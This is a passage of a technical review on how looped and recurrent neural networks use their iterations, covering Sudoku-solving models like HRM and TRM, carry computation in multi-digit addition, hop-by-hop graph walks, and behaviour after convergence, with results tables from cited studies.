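Extra attempts at each puzzle helped much more. Ren and Liu made nine copies of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, which doesn't change its logic, and took a majority vote among the runs that finished. This raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Voting across ten versions of the model saved during training gave 64.2%, and combining all three methods gave 96.9%. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses, since extra attempts should matter less to a model that reasons its way to an answer.

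That argument is not decisive, because a systematic search with a time limit can also benefit from relabelling if the new labels change which possibility it tries first. A sudden solution doesn't rule out search either, since one wrong digit can keep many other cells wrong until the search corrects it, and the rest may then be solved quickly. States that stay near a false fixed point are better evidence against search, because a search should move on to different partial solutions.

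Some failures are also just unfinished runs. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, ran two versions of TRM on 1,000 very hard Sudokus, first for the usual 16 steps and then for 512:

| Version | Solved by step 16 | Solved by step 512 |
|---|---|---|
| With attention | 59.2% | 87.5% |
| Without attention | 74.4% | 91.9% |

In the attention version, the puzzles solved after step 16 took a median of 62 steps. At step 16 the states for these puzzles were still changing a great deal, so most had not settled on a wrong answer. But the solution again came suddenly. In 99.3% of these puzzles, the high-level state changed more at the solving step than at any earlier one.

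These results are consistent with either a long computation that needs more time or a series of guesses, since 512 steps allow many more guesses than 16. Difficulty ratings don't help distinguish the two, because the puzzles that remained unsolved had a slightly lower median rating than the others. Comparing solving times with the length of each puzzle's chain of deductions would be more informative.

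### Does the model use what the probes find?

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, give the best evidence that HRM builds on its earlier steps. In Sudoku runs, erasing the high-level state at the first step lowered the share of correct cells by 6.8 percentage points, while erasing it at the last step lowered the share by 26. Freezing this state after the first step lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, but freezing it around the eighth step made little difference. When they replaced it with the state from another puzzle, the output moved towards that puzzle and even changed some of the digits given at the start.

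So the high-level state holds a developing answer that later steps use. Rodrigues and Kang call the process iterative refinement, and their average error curves fall steadily, which is compatible with the sudden solutions Ren and Liu observed on individual puzzles. The two-level design does not seem essential, since a looped transformer with a single state solved slightly more Sudokus than HRM.

On mazes, the answer largely settled after the first update of the high-level state. Replacing the low-level state with one from another maze at any step from the fourth onwards reduced the share of valid routes by 43% to 56%. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step.

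Rodrigues and Kang also trained linear probes to detect broken Sudoku rules, and the probes were right about 88% of the time. But removing the directions the probes found changed the answers no more than removing random directions did. They then tried a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a state down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing the 50 most active features reduced Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones reduced it by 3.4.

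In Sokoban, by contrast, patterns from probes could redirect the player or a box. The tests differed, since Bush and colleagues added a pattern while Rodrigues and Kang removed one, and a model that stores the same information in several places could lose one copy without much harm. Even so, the Sokoban researchers identified the filter that extends a path by one square, while nobody has yet found a comparable part of HRM that makes a single Sudoku deduction.

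## What do the iterations show on multi-digit addition?

People add long numbers from right to left because each digit can depend on a carry from the column to its right. A looped network that worked the same way should correct its early answers in that order. There is little evidence so far that any network does this, partly because the best-known addition models write their answers in a format that removes most of the difficulty.

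### Carries as a prefix computation

A column can affect a carry in one of three ways. If its two digits add up to 10 or more, it generates a carry. If they add up to 8 or less, it stops any carry that arrives. If they add up to exactly 9, it passes on whatever it receives. The sum 2745 + 1258 contains all three cases:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column sum | 2 + 1 = 3 | 7 + 2 = 9 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 5 + 8 = 13 |
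| Effect | Stops | Passes on | Passes on | Generates |

Adding each column without carries gives 3993. A serial method that moved the carry by one column per step would then display:

| Step | Display |
|---|---|
| Column sums without carries | 3993 |
| Carry enters the tens | 3903 |
| Carry enters the hundreds | 3003 |
| Carry enters the thousands | 4003 |

These displays are a worked example of a serial method, not an observation from a trained network.

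A faster method combines neighbouring columns before the carry arrives. The tens and hundreds above both pass a carry on, so together they act like a single column that passes a carry on. A longer stretch of columns has the same effect as its higher part, unless that part passes carries on, in which case it has the same effect as its lower part. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) call this rule TriAdd in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. The result doesn't depend on how the columns are grouped, so carries are a prefix computation, and a parallel scan can find them by doubling the stretch it covers at each step. Both methods could produce the same displays on a four-digit sum, but if a carry has to cross 15 columns that each sum to nine, the serial method needs 16 steps and the scan needs four.

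A carry depends only on the columns back to the nearest one that doesn't sum to nine, whereas a running sum depends on every earlier bit. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 10 sum to nine, so in random numbers 90% of columns determine their outgoing carry regardless of the incoming one. Even a display that ignored carries would have about half of its digits right. *Fast Arithmetic in Algorithmic Self-Assembly* (2013) describes an adder made of self-assembling tiles that exploits the fact that carries usually depend on only a few columns. Its average time grows with the logarithm of the number of bits, although its worst-case time grows in proportion to that number.

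Tests on random sums can miss a failure to carry because long carries almost never occur in them. The chance that a carry travels k columns is about 2⁻ᵏ in binary and 10⁻ᵏ in decimal. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) found such failures in the Neural GPU, an early looped network that Kaiser and Sutskever introduced. Most of the trained decimal models became unreliable when a carry had to travel more than six digits.

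### From 20 digits to 100

To add two numbers, a network first has to match the digits that have the same place value. McLeish and colleagues suspected that transformers find this harder than the addition itself. Their Abacus embeddings give each digit a learned code for its place in its number, so the units digits of both numbers and the answer share one code, and the tens digits share another.

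A model trained on 20-digit numbers would normally never learn the codes for later places. To prevent this, McLeish and colleagues started the count at a random value between 1 and 100 during training, so the model also learned codes up to about 120. In tests, the count started at 1. Five models trained with a slightly larger range of starting values correctly answered at least 95% of sums with numbers of up to 120 digits, six times the training length.

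Looping improved these results further. On sums with numbers of 21 to 100 digits, a standard transformer with Abacus embeddings got 92.9% of answers completely right. Adding recall and looping raised this to 99.1%. The most accurate design with an effective depth of 16 had eight layers and two iterations. It made half as many errors as a 16-layer untied model that also had recall, and had 64 million weights instead of 122 million.

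Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues similarly found that a block of k layers looped L times nearly matched an untied model with k × L layers on addition, and clearly beat a single pass through the k layers. Repeating a block can provide much of the benefit of separate layers, but a model with two iterations has only one readout before its final answer.

The addition models handled 100-digit numbers with the same number of iterations as in training, whereas the prefix-sum networks needed extra iterations for longer strings. The addition models therefore can't have relied on moving a carry a fixed distance at each iteration across the whole sum.

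### One sum over 16 iterations

McLeish and colleagues used a model with a single layer and 16 iterations. They gave it one sum with a 100-digit answer and plotted the probabilities of possible output tokens after successive iterations. The plot covers six places: the answer's three lowest digits (9, 1 and 9), its two highest digits (0 and 1, in the order the model writes them), and the marker that ends the answer. The model's final output is correct at all six.

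They say the plot shows predictions improving over the iterations, but they don't say when each digit settles. They cut the plot off before iteration 16 to make it readable, and write that these models "maintain a fixed point to 16 iterations and beyond". They don't report how much the hidden state changes, and an unchanging output is weaker evidence of a fixed point than an unchanging state.

A single example can't show whether low digits usually settle before high ones or whether long carries take more iterations. This plot also leaves out the 95 digits in the middle of the answer. Even the gradual improvement may come from the progressive loss, which has weight α = 1 in the default settings. If α has the same meaning as in Bansal and colleagues' work, the model was trained only on this loss.

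The bigger problem is that the model writes its answer one digit at a time, starting with the units, so it can use all the lower digits of the answer when it computes the next one. *The Confidence Shortcut* explains that this makes carrying easy because an answer digit, together with the two digits above it in the sum, reveals whether its column sent out a carry. In 2745 + 1258, the hundreds column adds 7 and 2, but its answer digit is 0. A carry must therefore have come in, which brought the total to 10 and sent a carry out. The model can then compute the thousands digit as 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 without using the tens or units columns.

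The model runs 16 iterations for each digit it writes, and two columns contain enough information to determine that digit, however long the chain of carries is. Most of the sequential work can therefore happen between written digits instead of between iterations. The model may use the iterations for each digit to find the right column first and then add, but a plot of output probabilities can't separate those steps.

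*Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time* argues that earlier successes with looped addition relied on specially structured training or decoding. Its looped transformers have a separate stopping point for each token and no explicit encoding of a digit's place. In three training setups, they averaged over 99% accuracy on numbers up to 1.8 times as long as those in training. McLeish and colleagues achieved a larger increase in length, but their model received more help with lining up the digits.

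### Matching the iterations to the problem

In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) used a different format. They trained a three-layer block, with recall but no position codes, to add binary numbers and output every digit of the answer at once, highest digit first. All the carries had to be worked out during the iterations, because there were no finished digits to reveal them.

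The model ran for n iterations to add two n-bit numbers, and the loss covered only the final output. The training numbers had at most 19 bits. Fan and colleagues expected the varying lengths to teach reusable steps, since the same block had to finish a short sum after a few iterations and a longer one after more. The trained models added numbers ten bits longer than any in training almost perfectly, while ordinary transformers that wrote one digit at a time failed at that length. A much deeper untied model that output all digits at once was less accurate even on the lengths it was trained on.

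Fan and colleagues chose n because they could write a short program that solves the task in n + 1 repeated steps:

1. Add the two bits in each column modulo two, ignoring carries.
2. Mark each column where both bits are 1, since it generates a carry.
3. Shift the result of step 1 so that each carry lines up with the next higher column, then repeat with the shifted result and the carries as the new numbers.

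For 011 + 001 (3 + 1 in binary), the partial sums are 010, 000 and finally 100. The carry moves one column per step, as in the decimal example.

However, the program would not produce this readable sequence at the output. Its shift in step 3 moves the partial sum one position towards the answer at every step, so the digits line up with the answer positions only at the end. A network that followed the program exactly would contain a correct partial sum at every step, but a readout at the answer positions would show the digits in the wrong places. A probe at the right positions could find them. The trained network can't follow the program at exactly one step per iteration, because it has n iterations instead of n + 1, but three layers may be able to perform more than one step in one iteration.

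Fan and colleagues examined the output after every iteration, but they measured only the loss and the accuracy on the complete answer. An answer with one wrong digit counts the same as one with twenty, so these curves can show when the sum is finished but not how it develops. Accuracy was almost perfect at the iteration where the model was most confident. The addition models then kept the correct answer for some further iterations, although they were not trained to do so.

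Their test numbers were also random. In random binary addition, half of all columns pass a carry on, so most 30-bit sums contain only short runs of such columns. The results therefore don't establish that the models can move a carry across all 30 columns. The need to run for n iterations may also come from the training schedule rather than from the carries.

### Following a carry through the loop

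In a pilot study, Zhang and colleagues included a simpler carrying task, adding one to a binary number written with its lowest bit first. This means flipping every bit up to and including the first 0. They trained 64 looped transformers on either this task or running parity. All were perfect on the training lengths, but accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0% to 100%.

Tests on the settled state could not explain these differences. Zhang and colleagues skipped one iteration at a time in the 50 models that solved enough longer examples, and no correct answer changed. Skipping an iteration makes no difference once a model has reached a fixed point, however it found the carries, so this result doesn't show that the iterations did nothing. For the same reason, the fixed point in McLeish and colleagues' models is little evidence of how those models add.

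Zhang and colleagues measured moving frontiers on parity and the rearrangement tasks, but not on carries. Apart from work on the large looped language model Huginn, there seems to be no published study that decodes the carry in each column after every iteration.

A suitable experiment would test a model that outputs all digits at once on additions where a carry must cross a chosen number of columns that each sum to nine. As on prefix sums, the number of iterations needed to get the digit past those columns right should grow linearly with the number of columns for a serial method and logarithmically for a parallel scan. It might also stay constant, because the model could attend directly to the nearest earlier column that doesn't sum to nine. Patching only that column would then test whether the distant digit depends on it.

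### Carries in ordinary transformers

Ordinary transformers can handle long carries with few layers. Quirke, Neo and Barez trained 46 small models, most with two or three layers, on addition, subtraction or both. The models wrote the highest digit first, so in a sum such as 555 + 448 = 1003, the first digit depends on a carry from the units. An earlier one-layer model failed on such sums, giving 0901 instead of 1001 for 555 + 446. Quirke and colleagues added many long carries to the training data, and 29 of the 46 models made fewer than ten errors in a million questions.

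Quirke and colleagues found that the accurate addition models, and those trained on both operations, contained the same set of components for adding the digits in each column, detecting carries, and combining the carries across columns. They used activation patching in four of these models to change only the carry that decided a particular answer digit. This changed the digit, while similar patches that left the deciding carry alone did not.

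The models detected each column's own carry early, but worked out carries across runs of nines only shortly before writing the digit that needed the result. Several attention heads delivered the same carry, so removing one often had little effect. For one five-digit model, Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the activity of the others with its average. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but none when 48 random components were kept instead. The researchers did not establish which head, if any, identifies the column that decides a carry.

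Larger language models also show little sign of carries moving from column to column as depth increases. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), linear probes for carries in three-digit sums began to improve around layer 14 and were almost perfect for the units, tens and hundreds by layer 19. Probes for the finished sum were also almost perfect by about that layer. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, where column sums and incoming carries suddenly became readable together.

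*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) replaced the activity of the components that handle one digit with their activity from a sum that produces a carry. The components for different digits worked largely independently, which suggests that separate mechanisms handle the carries. These studies show that a network with attention can add correctly without ever producing the sequence 3993, 3903, 3003, 4003. They cover untied models and mostly short sums, so they don't rule out a moving carry in a looped model.

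## Does each iteration take one step of a graph walk?

The obvious way to find the node four links ahead in a graph walk is to follow one link at a time. Some trained looped networks follow exactly one link per iteration. Others follow two or more in a single iteration, and some have iterations in which they follow none.

### What looped transformers can do in principle

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2024), in *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers*, set the weights of looped transformers by hand to run graph algorithms, including breadth-first search, depth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths. Each iteration applies 15 to 22 layers, depending on the algorithm. Special attention heads read the graph from a table of links, so the number of weights doesn't grow with the graph. The networks made no errors on benchmark graphs with 64 nodes.

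Even in these networks, one step of the textbook algorithm can take several iterations. Dijkstra's algorithm repeatedly visits the closest unvisited node. The network finds that node by comparing one candidate per iteration, so each visit takes more iterations on a larger graph.

The construction also doesn't show that training would find such weights. The algorithms depend on sharp decisions, such as "if this path is shorter, replace the old one", which a network can only approximate with very steep functions. Correct weights then occupy a tiny region that training easily misses. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis tested this on the component that makes an if-else choice. Training didn't recover the correct weights even when it started from them with random noise of about one part in ten million added. They suggest that trained networks that do well on larger graphs may use algorithms without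 such decisions.

Other constructions need far fewer iterations than hops. Combining a table of links with itself doubles the number of hops it covers. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) proves that a simplified looped transformer can decide whether one node is reachable from another in a number of iterations that grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes.

Training can produce this kind of rapid growth if the architecture favours it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, trained a simplified model to say which pairs of nodes are connected. Its block multiplies three copies of the current state together, so each iteration triples the distance the state covers, from single links at the start to as many as 3, 9 and 27 links after one, two and three iterations. After training with three iterations on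 paths of four nodes, the model correctly labelled paths of 16 nodes when it ran for six iterations. The design of the block fixes the tripling, and training only affects how well the information about the graph survives the tripling. In an ordinary looped transformer, the pace has to come from training.

### Looped and untied models on a shuffled cycle

Sesodia and colleagues ask for the node H hops ahead on a shuffled 16-node cycle. In their example the start is node 3 and H is 4:

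3 → 11 → 6 → 2 → 9

The correct answer is 9. The prompt might list the links as 2 → 9, 11 → 6, 3 → 11 and 6 → 2, with the other twelve mixed in, so their order doesn't reveal the route. Training gives the model the answer but doesn't show that the walk passes through 11, 6 and 2.

Sesodia and colleagues compared a looped model that applies four layers eight times with an untied model of 32 layers. They trained each with five random seeds at three learning rates, which determine how far training moves the weights at each update. A run solved the task if its accuracy reached 80% at every distance from 1 to 15 hops:

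| Learning rate | Looped 4 × 8 | Untied, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Untied models solved the task at the middle rate but not at the highest, so the advantage of looping is that training succeeds over a wider range of settings. At the middle rate, the looped model also learned slightly faster, in 45,000 training steps on average compared with 55,000 for the untied model.

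The number of repetitions matters as well as the total depth. At the highest rate, models with an effective depth of 32 solved the task in at least four of five runs when they applied 8 layers four times, 4 layers eight times or 2 layers sixteen times. A model that reached the same depth by applying 16 layers twice never solved it.

Besides sharing weights, the looped models differ from the other kind in that they receive the iteration number and start training from different initial weights. The iteration number doesn't seem essential, since three of four looped runs solved the task without it.

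Both the looped and untied networks had trouble with longer cycles. With 32 nodes, one of three looped runs learned to make up to six hops, and the other two learned one hop or none. All three untied runs learned only one hop.

### A staircase in one model and a late rush in the other

Two models that give the same answers can reach them differently. The table lists the first layer at which Sesodia and colleagues' linear probes could find each node of a four-hop walk, in one run of each type. The column headings use the nodes from the example, but the results cover many different walks:

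| Model | Node 11 | Node 6 | Node 2 | Node 9 (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped 4 × 8 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Untied, learning rate 0.0003 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, extra training signal | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

In the looped model, the nodes appear a few layers apart, a pattern Sesodia and colleagues call a staircase. In the untied model, nothing past the starting node appears for 25 layers, and then all four nodes appear within five layers. This direct comparison, which was missing for prefix sums, supports the view that weight sharing favours gradual progress.

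But weight sharing isn't necessary for a staircase. The untied model in the last row was also graded on its output after layers 8, 16 and 24. With this extra grading, two of five runs solved the task at the highest learning rate, and both developed a staircase with uneven steps. A shared block may have a similar effect without the extra grading, because training adjusts the same weights for early and late iterations at once. Sesodia and colleagues leave the cause open.

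The cycle also allows a shortcut, because on 16 nodes, four hops backward lead to the same node as twelve hops forward. In the one run checked, a model with two layers and sixteen iterations didn't use it. Probes found all twelve nodes of the forward route, but only weak traces of the three intermediate nodes on the backward route.

### When the number of iterations doesn't match the number of hops

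Sesodia and colleagues used the staircase to count hops per iteration in eight-hop walks, including only runs with at least 95% accuracy.

The model had sixteen iterations, more than it needed. Two of three runs made about one hop per iteration, finished by iteration 12 and made no further hops. The third had the answer by iteration 10, but the probes never found the nodes at hops 2 to 7. That run answered 99% of the questions correctly, so a model can solve the task without an intermediate route that these probes can detect.

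With eight iterations, all three runs stayed close to one hop per iteration. They typically spent about two iterations on the first hop and later caught up by making two hops in a single iteration. With four iterations, both runs examined made several hops within an iteration and finished in the fourth.

Sesodia and colleagues conclude that the iteration budget determines how many hops a model makes per iteration. Their comparison can't fully establish this, because all three models have an effective depth of 32, so those with fewer iterations have larger blocks. An eight-layer block may make several hops simply because it has enough layers to do so. The speed law on prefix products is better evidence for the budget's effect, since Zhang and colleagues changed the budget of already trained models without changing the block size.

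### What the output head shows and what the probes find

The output head tracked the walk less consistently than the probes did. In one of the 4 × 8 runs, the two agreed well. On eight-hop walks, the output head predicted the fourth node with 53% probability after iteration 4, rising to 100% for the seventh node after iteration 7.

For each of the other budgets, the readout also followed the walk in only one run. With sixteen iterations, it gave the sixth node 77% probability after iteration 8. With four iterations, it gave the fourth node 46% probability after iteration 2 and the sixth node 41% after iteration 3, so the intermediate nodes were visible but uncertain. In the remaining runs, the readout showed only the final answer, usually at the very end, even where probes had found a staircase.

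Sesodia and colleagues patched in states from a second prompt with the same cycle but a different start, and found that how early a patch could change the answer varied between runs. On six-hop walks, two of the three runs they highlight gave the second prompt's answer every time if the patch came after iteration 2 or later. The other run did so only from iteration 6.

The copied state controls the answer, but this doesn't show that the state encodes the current node, such as node 6, and that the next iteration looks up the link from there. Because both prompts contain the same cycle, a state that held some other summary of the second walk could give the same result.

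Copying the state between prompts with different cycles is a stricter test. If the state only marked the current node, the model should finish the walk from that node along the original prompt's links. But only one of five 4 × 8 runs gave the expected node more often than chance, and that run did so 19% of the time.

One possible reason is that the state might record a link's position in the list instead of which node it belongs to, and that position would be wrong in another prompt. Another is that the test assumes the walk makes exactly one hop per iteration, but the first hop often took two iterations. A walk that was one hop behind would end at the wrong node even if its state perfectly marked the current node.

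### Same training goal, different pace

Wu and colleagues found even more variety between runs. Their models apply a two-layer block to graphs with ten nodes, each with one outgoing link. They trained the models on walks of one to eight hops and graded only the answer after the last iteration. Twelve models used eight iterations and five models used six. They then examined the readout on eight-hop walks.

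| Iterations in training | One node per iteration | Two nodes per iteration, then a pause | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 models | 2 models | 5 models |
| 6 | 0 models | 3 models | 2 models |

These counts compare the most common prediction after each iteration with the most common prediction after the previous iteration, so a single walk may differ from this pattern. The models in each row differed only in their random seeds. One irregular six-iteration model moved two nodes at first and then one at a time. In other models the readout jumped to a distant node, which may mean it briefly stopped reflecting the model's progress.

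The training budget therefore sets a minimum average pace on this task but doesn't determine the actual pace. Eight hops in eight iterations require an average of one hop per iteration, yet two models moved twice as fast and then stopped advancing. Six iterations require an average of 1⅓, and most models moved two hops per iteration. On prefix products, however, the speed usually stayed close to what the budget required.

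### Selecting a one-hop or two-hop move

Since the weights are the same in every iteration, only a difference in the incoming state can make a model without an iteration number move two nodes in one iteration and one in the next. Wu and colleagues tested this by changing the state on purpose. If h is the state and F is the shared block, the next state becomes

F(J(h)) instead of F(h)

J is a linear layer trained with the block frozen. It changes each position of the prompt separately and can't move information between positions, so the frozen block has to be what follows a link.

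In one experiment, a six-iteration model completed an eight-hop walk and then ran for one more iteration. A one-hop version of J was trained to make the model name the next node, and a two-hop version to make it name the node after that. On new graphs, the one-hop version worked in 99.6% of cases and the two-hop version in 98.2%. Without any change to the state, the model moved one hop in 48.2% of cases. The same block can therefore move one hop or two, depending on the state it receives.

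The control weakened quickly with repeated use. Applying the one-hop change twice gave the correct node in 93.6% of cases, but applying it a third time reduced this to 56.3%. The two-hop change's accuracy fell to 23.6% by the third use. After eight uses in mixed order, accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing among ten nodes. Each change was trained on states from an unmodified run, and its output may differ from those states in ways that accumulate with each use.

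How well a change worked twice in a row also depended on the model's original pace. Here are the results for the five six-iteration models:

| Original pace | One-hop change used twice | Two-hop change used twice |
|---|---|---|
| Two nodes per iteration (3 models) | 18–23% | 85–98% |
| Two nodes, then one | 94% | 68% |
| Irregular | 83% | 29% |

Models that normally moved two nodes at a time could repeat the two-hop move but not the one-hop move. This suggests that J selects among moves the block has learned and doesn't add new ones.

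### How attention chooses the next node

An attention head's pattern determines which prompt positions it reads, and its values are the content it collects from them. Wu and colleagues could separate the two, because patching only the pattern changes which positions the head reads without changing the content at those positions.

Suppose one run is at node C, and its graph has the link C → D. Another run is at node A, and its graph has the links A → B and C → E. Without a patch, the second run outputs B. If it receives the first run's attention pattern, it should look up node C in its own graph and output E. If it instead receives the head's complete output from the first run, it should output D, because the content comes from the first graph.

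Wu and colleagues found that copying the attention pattern of one selected head gave E in 77.8% of cases, and copying its output gave D in 80.9%. The attention pattern therefore identifies the link to follow, and the values supply the node at the other end. The researchers report the same distinction in a language task with the looped model Ouro.

The success of this test makes the failed patches between different cycles less surprising. Wu and colleagues aligned their two prompts so that a pattern copied from one run pointed to the right place in the other. Sesodia and colleagues shuffled their lists of links, so a state that stored a position in the list would not carry over from one run to another.

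Much of the difference between one-hop and two-hop moves also comes from the attention patterns. Wu and colleagues ran the same model with the one-hop change and with the two-hop change, then swapped the attention patterns in the second layer of the block between the runs. After the swap, the one-hop run made two hops in 65.9% of cases, up from 0.1%, and the two-hop run made one hop in 78.5% of cases, up from 0.5%. A plausible explanation is that the second layer looks up the link from the current node for a one-hop move and from the next node for a two-hop move.

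These figures are averages over three models that Wu and colleagues chose because their readouts showed both kinds of move. Models with a single fixed pace may work differently. The patches also fell well short of 100%, so other parts of the state must matter too.

### Walks through facts stored in the weights

In the walks so far, the prompt contains every link. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained models to remember the links as facts and gave them only a starting point and a list of relations. A question such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" requires two facts, one leading from the song to John Lennon and the other from Lennon to Yoko Ono. The actual training data used invented entities and relations.

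An untied model may store the fact about Lennon's spouse only in an early layer. By the time it has identified Lennon, it has passed that layer and can't use the fact. A looped model runs the same layer again in the next iteration, so it can still use the fact.

Kohli and colleagues tested this with facts that the models had learned individually but never combined in training. An untied eight-layer model could identify the intermediate entity but never completed the second hop. A four-layer block applied twice learned to do both. Early in training, the looped model answered familiar questions without a readable intermediate entity, which suggests that it had memorized the answers. The intermediate entity became readable later, and the model began answering the new combinations correctly only after that.

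The experiments on longer walks used 200 entities and 10 relations, and added harder questions only after the model had mastered easier ones. Models with a four-layer block learned walks of up to 13 hops with six iterations and 16 hops with seven or eight, or about two hops per iteration. Running more iterations than in training extended the range to 17 hops for the six-iteration model and 24 for the eight-iteration model. This is good evidence that the models learned a reusable step, although each step evidently covers more than one hop.

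An earlier version of the task gave a misleading result. Models trained on walks of up to 40 hops also did well at 80 hops, even when trained with only four iterations. To follow every hop, they would have had to make several in each layer. Kohli and colleagues replaced individual states during 60-hop walks and found that only the last few relations had much effect on the answer. In that graph, many starting points led to the same place after a few hops, so the models could ignore most of the walk. Kohli and colleagues removed this shortcut by ensuring that two entities never lead to the same entity through the same relation, which keeps different starting points separate to the end.

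### How far one iteration carries a change

*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal states of Kohli and colleagues' models. Linear probes found the intermediate entities in the correct order, as on the shuffled cycles. A model always trained with six iterations needed four to reach 80% accuracy on six-hop walks, while a model trained with a varying number needed two, or three hops per iteration.

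The second model had also trained on longer walks, so the varying budget isn't the whole reason. When Massoli and colleagues compared new models at the same stage of training, those with a varying budget were at most one iteration faster on short walks and up to one iteration slower on the longest walks.

They also measured directly how far a single iteration can carry a change. In ten-hop walks, they located the frontier, the last entity that the probes could find with confidence after finding all those before it. They then replaced only the part of the state that identified this entity, taking the replacement from a walk that had reached a different entity but had the same relations still to follow. After one more iteration, the probes found the new entities one and two hops ahead in 81% to 98% of cases, and the one three hops ahead in 31% to 71%. The change barely affected the entity four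 hops ahead. One iteration of this model therefore advances the walk by two or three hops.

The final answer changed to match the new walk in 79% to 99% of cases. From the second iteration onwards, changing random parts of the state by the same amount was far less effective. When the replacement came from a walk that had reached the same entity by a different route, the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases, so the rest of the walk depends on the current entity and not on how the model got there. Sesodia and colleagues' patches mostly failed to show this marker-like behaviour. It may be easier to achieve with stored facts, because every question refers to the same graph.

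### When does one iteration take one step?

Each iteration most reliably takes one step of the walk when the model is trained to do so. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of models with eight iterations. The models in each pair had the same initial weights and training examples, but one was graded only on the final answer, while the other was also graded on naming the next node after each iteration. When run for a ninth iteration, all five models graded after each iteration moved one node further, while all five graded only on the final answer stayed at the answer.

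Step-by-step grading also made the models less flexible. With a trained change to the state, they made a one-hop move in 100% of cases but a two-hop move in only 13.2%. For the models with final grading, the rates were 66.5% and 50.5%.

Without such grading, one hop per iteration is common but not guaranteed when the model has about as many iterations as hops. With fewer iterations, a model that follows the links one by one has to make several hops in some iterations. A block of several layers can do this easily because different layers can make successive hops.

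A single hop can also take several iterations. Massoli and colleagues trained models with an eleven-layer block to recall facts from invented biographies, such as a person's birthplace or employer. Each question needs only one lookup. They measured how soon the answer became readable, using a fitted lens, which is a small linear layer trained to translate an intermediate state for the model's own output head. The table gives the number of iterations before the lens recovered 95% of the information that it could recover at the end:

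| Biographies stored | Model with 4 iterations | Model with 8 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 50,000 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 3.8 | 6.7 |

The block is the same size in every case, but the models with twice the budget took almost twice as long to do the same lookup. The extra time was unnecessary, because when Massoli and colleagues graded the answer after every iteration and gave each iteration its own final normalization, almost all of the information was readable after the first iteration. This held in all eight configurations they tried, including models with 100,000 biographies.

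## What happens when iteration continues after the answer is found?

Nothing in a looped network signals that it has reached the answer. The experimenter chooses the number of iterations, and if there are more than the problem needs, the block keeps changing a state that already gives the right answer.

After the answer is found, the state may reach a fixed point, which further iterations leave unchanged. It may instead enter a limit cycle and repeat the same set of states. Or it may drift until the readout becomes wrong, which is called overthinking.

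Whether the state reaches a fixed point or a limit cycle doesn't determine whether the network overthinks, because overthinking is a change in the answer, not in the state. Suppose the state is a single number, the block reverses its sign, and the readout is the number's absolute value. Starting from 3, the state alternates between 3 and −3 forever, but the readout is always 3. A network can also settle at a fixed point with a wrong answer, as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) does on some hard Sudokus.

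### How networks without recall lose the answer

Bansal and colleagues ran their networks far beyond the 30 iterations used in training, on 48-bit prefix sums and 13 × 13 mazes. The accuracy of networks without recall rose at first and then collapsed, with a peak at around iteration 40 on mazes. Networks with recall kept their accuracy at high iteration counts. Networks without recall also lost correct answers on 24-bit strings, which are shorter than the training strings, so problem difficulty doesn't explain the collapse.

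The researchers also measured how far the state moved in each iteration, ‖φₜ − φₜ₋₁‖. This distance exploded in networks without recall but shrank in those with recall, even when the input was random noise instead of a maze. They concluded that their networks converge to fixed points and need no stopping rule.

Labovich explains why a network without recall has trouble whether or not it is stable. Such a network receives the problem only through its starting state. If a fixed point attracts nearby states, small differences between starting states shrink exponentially, and the problem's influence shrinks with them. If the fixed point doesn't attract nearby states, the network will almost never settle there. The problem can still determine which fixed point a stable network reaches, but this largely fails to carry over to inputs of another size. In experiments, transformers without recall had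 some success on chess and Sudoku, where the size never changes. None of those trained on 32-bit prefix sums solved any 512-bit strings.

### Where is the problem stored?

To find out what the state contains, Bansal and colleagues damaged it in several ways while networks were solving 13 × 13 mazes. The table gives the average number of iterations to a solution, with the best accuracy in brackets. For the swapped states, the count evidently starts at the swap:

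| Network | No damage | Noise after iteration 1 | Zeros at iteration 1 | Another maze's state after iteration 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recall, ordinary loss | 27.7 (87%) | – (0%) | – (0%) | – (0%) |
| No recall, progressive loss | 16.9 (95%) | – (0%) | – (0%) | – (0%) |
| Recall, ordinary loss | 23.5 (100%) | 35.7 (100%) | 35.0 (96%) | 33.9 (97%) |
| Recall, progressive loss | 22.1 (100%) | 25.1 (100%) | 22.5 (100%) | 28.8 (100%) |

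Recall lets the network rebuild what it loses to noise. Without it, the state holds the only copy of the maze, so noise damages both the problem and the partial solution.

The networks without recall were bound to fail after the researchers set their state to zero. As Bear and colleagues note, these designs have no bias terms, the constants that a layer can add to its output, so a state of zeros stays at zero. The recall networks' success is more informative because it means they can solve the maze without anything the encoder originally put into the state. They also recovered when the researchers set the state to zero after 50 iterations, when the networks had already solved the maze.

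In another test, the researchers moved the maze's endpoint two steps closer to the start after 50 iterations. The state still described the old route, and only the recalled input contained the change. The recall networks corrected the route within very few iterations, so they were still comparing their answer with the problem. The bit-flip test on prefix sums supports the same conclusion. The quick correction is also consistent with dead-end filling, because the leftover route beyond the new endpoint is a short dead end.

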